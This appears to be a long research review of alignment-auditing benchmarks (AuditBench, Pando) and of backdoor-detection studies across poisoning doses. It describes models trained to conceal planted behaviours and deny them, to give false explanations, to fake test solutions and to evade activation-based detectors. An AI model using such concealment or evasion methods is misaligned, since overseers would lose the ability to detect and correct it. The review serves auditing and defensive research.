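The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour, transcript training and synthetic-document training, with two ways of training the model not to confess it. To create data for the training against confession, the researchers instructed a separate language model to play PRISM-4, the fictitious model from the synthetic documents. An automated questioner tried to make it confess, and another language model rewrote the confessions so that they did not reveal the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the test model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) used the rewritten answers as good examples and the confessions as bad ones.

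Both methods also used 1,000 transcripts showing the planted behaviour, so that the model would not lose it while learning to conceal it. The synthetic-document models had therefore seen some examples of their behaviour as well as descriptions of it.

When Sheshadri and colleagues first released the models in March 2026, they reported that, without training against confession, transcript models confessed on about 9 per cent of test prompts and synthetic-document models on about 51 per cent. With that training, which used KTO, the rates were about 1 and 2 per cent. The researchers later corrected a fault in the KTO data, retrained the affected models and repeated the audits. The success rates below come from the corrected version.

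The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It is told that the target model has a planted behaviour, and it questions the model until it has written 25,000 tokens itself. It then submits ten predictions and succeeds if at least one is right. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same kind of agent but is stricter, counting a success only if the agent's final report names the specific preference, such as one for owls or Fanta.

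AuditBench's agent can always chat with the model and set its system prompt, the background instructions that precede a conversation. AuditBench tests the agent in 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each add a different tool. It runs each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

### Which tools helped

Five of the tools are white-box. Two are steering vectors, one for honesty and one that imitates the effect of prefilling a confession. The other three are a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which the researchers applied to the model's activations on 50 fixed, general prompts. The agent reads filtered results because the raw output is too long and noisy to use.

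The black-box tools include prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion, in which the model continues raw text with no chat format. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which the agent gives a hint to a second language model instead of writing prompts one at a time. The second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the answers. The remaining tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that turns brief instructions into long conversations with the model. The agent can read summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri's judge rated most concerning or bizarre.

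| Tool added to chat | Access | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of the same tools | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

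The three kinds of sampling gave the agent no advantage when it had to write its own prompts, but they were the best tools in the comparison when scaffolded with a second model that wrote prompts in bulk. The scaffolded tools also let the agent see many more of the audited model's answers, so part of their advantage may come from the agent reading more text.

The success rate depends heavily on how the researchers trained the test models. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of synthetic-document models with SFT, but in 22.2 per cent of audits of transcript models with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 per cent on synthetic-document models with SFT and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO, but its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of about 31 per cent on transcript models. Text completion works well on synthetic-document models because they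 learned their behaviour from plain documents, and continuing plain text brings out similar material.

White-box tools helped only on the easiest group, synthetic-document models with SFT. Chat alone succeeded in 40.2 per cent of audits of these models, and the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. On transcript models with SFT, the white-box average was within a point of chat alone. On models with KTO, it was 3.5 points below chat alone for synthetic-document models and 3.8 points below for transcript models.

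In the hardest group, transcript models with KTO, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only synthetic-document models with SFT would have recommended several of these tools. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

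### One behaviour and four tools

One of the 14 behaviours is a bias against regulating AI. The model expresses scepticism about regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation, and otherwise behaves normally. On the synthetic-document model with SFT, the agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using the sparse autoencoder.

The autoencoder's output for the general prompts included features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. These features gave the agent a subject to ask about, but did not show whether the model took a side, or which one. The agent then questioned the model on AI policy until the answers showed that it opposed regulation of AI but not of other things.

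A difference between 1 and 8 successes in 16 runs each would be unusual by chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.016). But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 672 combinations of model and additional tool to illustrate a tool that helped. The model was also one of 12 on which they had tuned their tools, including the threshold that determines which autoencoder features the agent sees. Across all the models, the autoencoder gave little benefit for any kind of training.

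Other tools did better on the same model. The auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with both scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The autoencoder found real evidence here, but an auditor with black-box access and a good way of generating prompts would not have needed it.

This case also shows how much a single behaviour can affect the averages. Each of the four groups contains only 14 models, one per behaviour. The autoencoder and oracle results on this one model account for about 1.8 of the 6.7 points by which white-box tools beat chat alone in the easiest group.

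White-box tools did not help the agent find Contextual Optimism, which is triggered when the user is an Anthropic researcher. Chat alone rarely revealed it either, because the agent had no reason to claim to work there. With scaffolded user persona sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the synthetic-document model with SFT and in 14 of 16 on the transcript model. Many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

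### From evidence to a correct answer

Testing a tool with an agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also developed cheaper tests that leave out the investigation. In one, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge that knows the behaviour marks whether each piece of output is strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the agent's success, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

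One reason for the gap is that agents neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on the synthetic-document behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. The agent also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

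Prefilling worked much better when the agent did not have to choose how to use it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying it. For example, one model adapts its answers to a female user but denies knowing her gender. They applied each tool themselves and gave the output to a language model that tried to guess the secret. Prefilling-based methods performed best for all three families. In AuditBench, prefilling was no better than chat alone until a second model wrote the openings. The two studies used different secrets and models, but the comparison suggests that part of a tool's apparent value depends on who chooses its inputs.

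Wrong or irrelevant output can also divert an agent from a strategy that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. About half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent then investigated the false confessions.

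Agents also fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Someone who already knew the planted behaviour would see the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model would tailor its answers to the tests. Similarly, Petri's summaries of a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic described this pattern directly, but agents mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

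People can have the same difficulty. In the main sandbagging game, the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying on a white-box probe, but did not trust it enough to do so. The team had some reason for this, since the probe also raised false alarms on other models. A more capable agent might use noisy evidence better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

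The gap makes a dose-response curve harder to interpret. Suppose a planted behaviour becomes stronger and an autoencoder's output contains more evidence of it, but the agent never asks the right follow-up question. The detection rate stays flat even though the tool responds to dose. Plotting a curve for the tool's raw output next to the agent's success rate would show whether the tool or the agent was responsible. *How to train your model organism* (2026) takes a step towards this by scoring the relevant information in each tool's output separately from the agent's investigation.

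### Whether stronger behaviours were easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each AuditBench model's behaviour as its expression rate on relevant prompts. A language model wrote 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out, and a judge scored the AuditBench model's responses on a ten-point scale. Strength was the share of scenarios that scored at least 5. All 56 models scored higher than the original Llama, but their rates differ because the researchers did not try to match them.

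When the agent could only chat with the model, it most easily found the behaviours that appear in most conversations. It reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. It often missed Contextual Optimism and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which come up only in particular conversations. This looks like the rising curve that the dose-response argument predicts.

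However, these groups differ mainly in how often an ordinary conversation triggers the behaviour, which the strength measure leaves out. Suppose one model flatters users in 60 per cent of the scenarios designed for flattery, and another overpraises Anthropic researchers in 90 per cent of the scenarios designed for that. If almost every conversation invites flattery but only one in a hundred of the agent's messages mentions Anthropic, the agent sees flattery in about 60 per cent of answers and overpraise in 0.9 per cent. An agent limited to chat would then find the flattery more easily because its trigger is more common, even though its expression rate is lower.

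Sheshadri and colleagues give exact counts for two planted behaviours, which show how much the choice of tool matters. The animal-welfare models withhold information when users might harm animals, and the deferential models agree with users who are wrong. Each row below covers the same eight models, four for each behaviour.

| Tool | Animal welfare identified | Deference identified |
|---|---|---|
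| Chat alone | 60 of 64 runs | 17 of 64 runs |
| Chat with Petri transcripts | 37 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

With chat alone, the agent found concern for animals much more often than deference, but with Petri's transcripts it found them about equally often. The models were the same in both cases, so a difference in strength alone cannot explain the gap seen with chat. Changing the tool also raised detection of the bias against AI regulation on a single model from 1 run in 16 to 15.

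Differences between the four kinds of training are also hard to attribute to strength. Synthetic-document models may have been easier to audit because they showed their behaviours more strongly, or because they had been trained on thousands of descriptions of those behaviours and tended to repeat them. Their higher confession rate before the second step of training supports the latter explanation but does not rule out the former. Separating the two would require models that express their behaviours at the same rate.

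*How to train your model organism* looks for such relationships across test models with planted clinical biases. Among models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, it revealed more in those with higher accuracy in their own domain (0.49). Neither chat quality nor accuracy measures dose directly, and both correlations concern the lens's output, not the agent's success. Still, the paper found that the relationships depended on the planted bias, so pooling different behaviours in one curve could hide them.

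The strength measurements are imprecise. If a model shows its behaviour in 35 of 50 scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 56 to 81 per cent. The choice of scenarios adds more uncertainty. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that their smaller Qwen3-14B models also showed the planted behaviours, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using its own prompts and stricter criteria, passed only 7 of the 13 it checked. Errors this large in measured strength tend to flatten the observed relationship between strength and detection, so a weak trend across AuditBench's models would not show that the true relationship is weak.

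## Planted decision rules and the comparison with asking the model

One of AuditBench's white-box tools is a steering vector that imitates the effect of prefilling a confession. If the vector makes a model confess, an auditor might have got the same confession by typing a few words, without access to the activations. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. If a model will disclose its rule when prompted well, a white-box tool may look useful only because it triggers the same disclosure.

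Unequal budgets can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a personal recap by one of the project's researchers, points out that AuditBench ran Petri with a high budget but gave the auditor sparse-autoencoder results for only 50 fixed prompts. The Pando benchmark therefore controls both what a model will disclose and how many of its answers the auditor sees.

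### How the benchmark works

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small open model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a planted rule. The questions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a policy was violated. Every input has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as leather or cloth for the interior, and five are numbers, such as the price.

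Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree with a depth of 1 to 4. A tree of depth *d* tests *d* of the ten fields one after another. Each path through the tree ends in a yes or a no, with two paths at depth 1 and 16 at depth 4. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples in about a thousand wordings, then tested it in a format it had not seen.

The models fall into three groups of 240, which differ in what they learned to write after the answer:

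- Faithful explanation: the model gives the fields and conditions that decided the answer.
- No explanation: the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- False explanation: the model gives the correct answer under its rule, but explains it with a different tree that uses none of the same fields.

The auditor uses two language models. GPT-5.1 reads ten inputs with the test model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of those 90 on which the prediction matches the test model's answer, so it measures how well the auditor can predict the test model and is not a detection rate. Zhong and colleagues split the 100 inputs evenly between yes and no answers, so guessing scores about 50 per cent.

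Zhong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a model that answers yes to the policy-violation question. Oversight is low, logging is off, and the estimated risk is 90 out of 100. These three fields decide the answer. The auditor gets an explanation by prefilling "yes, because" and letting the model continue. A faithful model cites the low oversight, the lack of logging and a risk above 70. A model trained to explain falsely cites an unauthorised user, a request complexity above 80 and a user trust score below 50.

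Everything in the false explanation is true of this input, where the user is unauthorised, the complexity is 85 and the trust score is 22. Checking the explanation against the input therefore cannot show that the explanation is false. The auditor would need an input on which the two rules give different answers.

### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. If *A* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

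*A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, measured here in nats. It is how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already reveal. Learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question gives about 0.69 nats of information. The limit is zero if the tool adds no information, and √0.005, or about 7 percentage points, if it adds 0.01 nats.

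The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 60 per cent, the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time. A tool can improve accuracy only by shifting such probabilities, so the gain cannot exceed the average shift. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how large that shift can be for a given amount of new information.

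The limit is loose, because it allows a gain of 59 points for a tool that reveals the answer completely, when the largest possible gain over a coin toss is 50. It also applies only to ideal predictors. A real auditor may overlook something in the ten examples, and a tool that points it out can raise the auditor's score without adding information.

### What helped, and when

Two of the tools use gradients. The simpler one measures how much a small change in each input token would shift the model's preference for "yes" over "no", then adds up the results for each field. The other, relevance patching (RelP), changes how the gradient calculation passes back through the network. *RelP* (2025) found that this estimates the effect of swapping activations more accurately than attribution patching, the standard gradient shortcut. The comparison also includes circuit tracing, which builds a graph of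 how features influence one another and the output.

The table shows average accuracy over all depths and scenarios. The 90 per cent confidence intervals are about 2 points either side.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
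| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

On the faithful models, RelP raised accuracy by 6.4 points over the examples alone, while prefilling "because" raised it by 8.8 points with no access to the model's internals. Without that comparison, the confounder would make RelP's gain look like a clear success for a white-box tool.

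When explanations were absent or false, the gradient methods did best, adding roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, the autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition. False explanations misled the auditor that read them. It named fields from the false rule 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 15.2 per cent expected by chance.

The comparison in the main experiment differs slightly from the one in the proof. The proof is about giving a tool to an auditor who already has an explanation, but in the experiment only the prefilling auditor saw one. The faithful condition therefore compares RelP with asking the model, and does not show how much RelP would help an auditor who had also asked.

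Another baseline casts doubt on how much of the gradient gain came from information inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and classifies each new input by a vote among the rest. It uses neither internal information nor explanations, but it scored 77.1 per cent on models with no explanation and 78.5 per cent on those with false ones, where it nearly matched RelP. The program has an unfair advantage, because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a tree. Still, its results show that GPT-5.1 did not extract everything from the ten examples, so some of RelP's benefit may have come from helping GPT-5.1 use them.

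The evidence for internal information is stronger when the auditor's task is to name the fields in the rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the auditor's answers with F1. On models with no explanation, RelP reached 78.4 per cent, the voting program 68.0 and the examples alone 61.6.

Poor use probably does not explain why the other tools failed. The researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the auditor. The agent tried 78 versions, including some with autoencoder features and attention weights. The best version beat RelP by only about 1 to 2 points and used no new source of information.

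### When models can explain themselves without training

The no-explanation condition does not fully prevent disclosure. According to the recap, asking these models for a reason sometimes yields relevant information, although they never learned to explain their answers. This may be why prefilling scored slightly higher than the examples alone, both in accuracy and in naming the fields (an F1 of 65.7 per cent against 61.6).

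Larger models may disclose more. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices of 100 fictional characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between flats according to five attributes, such as ceiling height, each with a randomly generated weight. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

When Plunkett and colleagues asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights they inferred from its choices. The original GPT-4o's answers correlated at only 0.10, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. Training the model on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. The task is too different from Pando for a direct comparison, but a white-box tool that works better than asking a two-billion-parameter model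 may not work better than asking a much larger one.

### Why the gradient methods differed

Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores for fields came from which field it was, which value it had, and whether it was part of the planted rule. Only the last of these helps an auditor find the rule. The analysis used the five two-valued fields in 80 car models.

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
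|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Simple gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and one version of the autoencoder mostly showed which fields the model represented. A car's condition appears in every input, so the model represents it whether or not the rule uses it. The distinctive autoencoder features included about 123 references to condition on average when it was in the rule and 110 when it was not. They included no references to colour in either case. An auditor who saw many references to condition would learn little about the rule.

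Gradients measure how the answer responds to a field, which is closer to what the auditor needs to know. For all ten fields, both gradient methods distinguished rules that used the field from rules that did not, with an AUROC of at least 0.79. The autoencoder versions scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. However, this analysis relies on the written labels of the autoencoder features, so the low scores could be due to poor features or poor labels.

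### Complexity varies while strength stays near its ceiling

Pando does not test how detection changes with the strength of a planted behaviour. Every model had to follow its rule on more than 95 per cent of 2,000 validation inputs, and the researchers discarded and retrained those that failed, so the expression rate was always close to its maximum. Pando varied the rule's complexity instead, which had a large effect in models with no explanation.

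| Depth | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy with RelP | Field F1, examples only | Field F1 with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

RelP improved accuracy most at depths 2 and 3. At depth 1 there was little left to gain, and at depth 4 every method was close to guessing. Copying the answer of the most similar example scored 59.0 per cent at depth 4, better than the auditor with examples alone. RelP's advantage in naming fields was still about 23 points at that depth, so the auditor had useful information that it could not turn into a complete rule. With ten examples for 16 paths, at least six paths had no example.

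Depth is an imperfect measure of a rule's complexity because the answers at the ends of the paths are random, so some tests make no difference. *How to train your model organism* examined 80 of the car models and found that 10 of the 20 depth-2 rules could each be matched exactly on the 100 test inputs by a rule using one field. Among models with rules of the same depth, the auditor was more accurate when a one-field rule could better approximate the planted one, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.78 across nine methods.

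Complexity can also create a misleading link between a model's other properties and how easy it is to audit. The same paper found that rules were easier to recover from models with better general abilities. This was true even for the auditor that saw only the ten examples, whose results could not have depended on those abilities. Controlling for complexity largely removed this link, since simple rules are easier to recover and also do less damage to general abilities when planted. A study of strength has the same problem if its stronger behaviours are also simpler, because detection could then rise with strength even if strength had no effect.

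Results for complex rules are also less repeatable. In five runs on a depth-1 model, the RelP auditor recovered the rule every time. On a depth-3 model, its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 per cent, a far wider spread than the average differences between tools.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 3 to 50, which did not change the ranking of methods. With three examples, RelP scored about 10 points higher than the examples alone when explanations were absent or false. The gap narrowed as the number of examples grew, so RelP is most useful when an auditor can observe only a few of the model's answers.

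### Whether failure here predicts failure elsewhere

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on Pando are unlikely to succeed in real audits, because the benchmark is unusually favourable. Its rules are short, its fields have names, and each field occupies its own tokens, which makes it easy to add up gradients by field. A real model's behaviour may depend on something spread across a whole conversation. According to the recap, the negative results similarly deserve more trust than the positive ones.

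As with synthetic data, this holds only if the test is easier for the tool in question, and Pando may not be easier for every tool. All ten fields are always present, so a tool that reveals what a model represents adds little. In other audits, what the model represents is most of the answer. Cywiński and colleagues gave an auditor one ordinary conversation with a model that was hiding a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Adding logit-lens or autoencoder output significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, while output from the same tools applied to the original model generally did not. So two kinds of tool that failed on Pando found planted information here. Prefilling was still more effective, exceeding 90 per cent success for the instruction and the gender, so the finding does not show that an auditor needed these tools.

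How the models were trained may also matter, as Sheshadri and colleagues found for white-box tools in AuditBench. When *How to train your model organism* retrained 80 Pando models with another method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. The Pando team also used autoencoders trained on the original Gemma without adapting them to the test models. The recap gives cost and fairness as the main reasons, and a footnote adds that further training could leak extra examples of the rule.

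The argument is stronger when the auditor wants to know what causes a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked an agent to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would alter a behaviour that nobody had planted. The agent predicted no better with autoencoders, activation oracles or a tool that describes activations in free text than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt. But when the change did alter the behaviour, the free-text descriptions explicitly included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This resembles the failure on Pando, where the tools' outputs described what a model represented without showing what determined its answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, so their experiment does not show whether the advantage of gradient methods on Pando extends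 to unplanted behaviours.

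## Experiments that vary the strength of a planted behaviour

The Pando models all follow their rules almost perfectly, and the AuditBench models vary in strength, but not by design. Other researchers have varied strength deliberately, mostly in work on backdoors, and their detection curves differ in shape.

### A rising curve in image classifiers

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) come closest to measuring a full dose-response curve for a planted behaviour. They kept the ordinary training images fixed and varied the number of poisoned ones, which carried a tiny picture of an apple and a false label. At each dose on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained ten backdoored models and ten clean ones, and repeated the experiment three times. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and far more images, they could train only three models per dose.

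Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector searches for a trigger. An ordinary search often finds a pattern that would fool any classifier. On CIFAR-10, one search produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, so the model answered "airplane". Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore repair a copy of the suspect model with a little trusted data, then look for a pattern that fools the suspect model but not the repaired copy. They treat a larger difference between the two models' responses as stronger evidence of a planted behaviour.

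| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100% | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

As expected, detection on CIFAR-10 rises with the number of poisoned images and levels off once the backdoor works almost every time. The result for 50 images comes from a separate comparison of triggers. The plateau is well below 1, so the detector still ranks some backdoored models below clean ones even when the backdoor is highly reliable. With five poisoned images, the backdoor already works on 69 per cent of inputs, but the detector does little better than chance. An older search method, Neural Cleanse, scored lower for every number of poisoned images, so the curve depends on the detector as much as on the backdoor.

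A second version of the attack would give a different curve if detection were plotted against attack success. In this version, the apple appears only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. It needs 750 images to reach 60 per cent success, and the detector then scores 0.81, compared with 0.56 for the first version at 69 per cent. Lukas and Kerschbaum call the second version slightly more detectable at equal effectiveness, which understates a difference of 0.25. Detection differs even more between other triggers on ImageNet. A blended trigger works 56 per cent of the time and gives an AUROC of 0.95, while an adversarially crafted one works 46 per cent of the time and gives 0.55.

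Lukas and Kerschbaum also built a backdoor by controlling the training process instead of only adding poisoned images. It still worked at least 75 per cent of the time after they tried to repair the model, but the detector's AUROC was at most 0.66.

The curve does not show how often the detector identifies the trigger. Trigger searches often flagged larger models without reconstructing the real trigger. Detection and identification could therefore have quite different dose-response curves, even for the same tool and models.

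### Lighter and heavier training

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, report an early counterexample to the idea that stronger planted behaviours are easier to detect. They varied training intensity, meaning how closely the model fits the poisoned examples. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, using the moderate intensity usual in benchmarks as well as lighter and heavier training. Detection often worked best at the moderate intensity. Several training settings changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

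The models classified either film reviews or hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers, and the third is a weight classifier. They had done reasonably well on an ordinary TrojAI round, catching 81, 69 and 69 per cent of backdoored models.

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors give 18 comparisons. Compared with moderate training, light training made detection harder in 12 of them, and heavy training also did so in 12. Backdoored models were better at evading PICCOLO after light training and the other two detectors after heavy training. In the most extreme case, changing the training intensity reduced the weight classifier's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech models from 100 per cent to zero.

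Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and trigger, the backdoors worked 79 per cent of the time after light training, 87 per cent after moderate training and 96 per cent after heavy training. Detection often fell along with the expression rate when training was light, as expected from a dose-response argument, but it also often fell when training was heavy and the backdoors were most reliable. On film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, training intensity varied without any change in expression rate, as the backdoor worked 75 per cent of the time at all three intensities.

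The count of 12 in 18 is weaker evidence than it looks. If every comparison were a coin toss, at least 12 would go in this direction about 12 per cent of the time. However, PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The size of the largest drops and the explanations for each end of the range support the finding better than the count does.

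A trigger search tries to minimise a loss, which is low when a candidate trigger reliably produces the target label. In models with a sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues found that the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after light training and 0.6 after moderate training. A search of the lightly trained model would therefore probably reject the true trigger even if it found it. However, a loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with a backdoor that worked at least 74 per cent of the time, because in a task with two labels each success adds at most 0.69 to the sum being averaged. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

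Heavy training creates a different problem for the search. The model learns to react only to the exact trigger, so the loss is nearly flat across a wide region around the trigger and then drops steeply. Gradients in that flat region barely guide the search.

The weight classifier fails on heavily trained models for a third reason. It learns from models trained at ordinary intensities, and heavy training moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, so the weight statistics are unlike any it has learned to recognise. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at other intensities to its training set, which might well restore its accuracy. This part of the drop is due to poor calibration, whereas vanishing gradients would hinder any search that relies on gradients.

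No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of all three intensities. Reese and colleagues describe the TrojAI evaluators' test of rejected models, but it covers only the weak end of the range. In that test, the median detector lost little accuracy on question-answering models.

### Gradual and sudden installation

The shape of a detection curve depends partly on how the planted behaviour responds to training. In some experiments, the behaviour strengthens gradually. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor went from working occasionally to working almost always as the number of poisoned examples increased, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed flat.

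Other experiments found a threshold. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, four runs near the threshold that differed only in their random seed produced backdoors with success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

A planted behaviour can therefore have intermediate strength even when it is installed abruptly, but researchers cannot reliably produce that strength by choosing the number of training examples. They would have to train many models, measure how often each one expresses the behaviour, and group the models by that rate. A later experiment instead adjusted strength by merging weights.

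### Detectors that check inputs or training steps

Some studies vary the amount of poisoned training data but test something narrower than whether a method can find a planted behaviour in a finished model. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a detector that uses the model's unusually high confidence in its planted response to decide whether a particular input has triggered a backdoor. On one dataset, the share of triggered inputs it caught rose gradually as more of the training data was poisoned, and levelled off close to 100 per cent when 15 per cent of the data was poisoned.

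ConfGuard's false-alarm rate also changed with the dose, first rising and then falling. According to the paper, moderate poisoning made the model more confident on ordinary inputs, which triggered false alarms. Heavier poisoning left too few ordinary examples for the model to learn its normal task well, so its confidence dropped again. A dose-response curve would miss this pattern if false alarms were measured only once, on an unpoisoned model.

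*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also tries to recognise triggered inputs, and measures dose by training progress, testing language models after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples. For a simple trigger, every method it compares detected triggered inputs well after 4,096 samples. The paper also includes a model trained to hide its backdoor from tools that look for unusual activations. Those tools did worse on this model even after it behaved as intended on every test input, while the paper's own method, which does not depend on activation patterns, made no mistakes. Because the expression rate was already at its maximum, the tools' lower scores must have come from how the researchers planted the backdoor.

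*PoTS* (2025) describes an auditor that checks individual training steps instead of the finished model. When the poisoned share of the data rose from 10 to 25 per cent, the success rate of a backdoor in a Llama model with a billion weights rose from 56.4 to 88.1 per cent, but detection stayed about the same. According to the paper, an undeclared training step is much easier to notice than a change in the share of poisoned data within a step. The flat detection rate is reasonable because the auditor looks for dishonest training records, not the backdoor itself.

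### Reading the trace that fine-tuning leaves

The most informative experiment on language models concerns a form of model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even while it reads text about something else. Their method, the activation difference lens (ADL), works as follows:

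1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over all the samples, which leaves a constant shift.
3. Translate the five averages into tokens, using the logit lens and a second tool called Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs, inserts the average difference at the end, and records which tokens the model then predicts.
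4. Add each average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.
5. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an investigator agent, which may also send a few prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was about.

One of the test models had learned to give risky financial advice. Patchscope returned tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling one's risk to earn more from shares.

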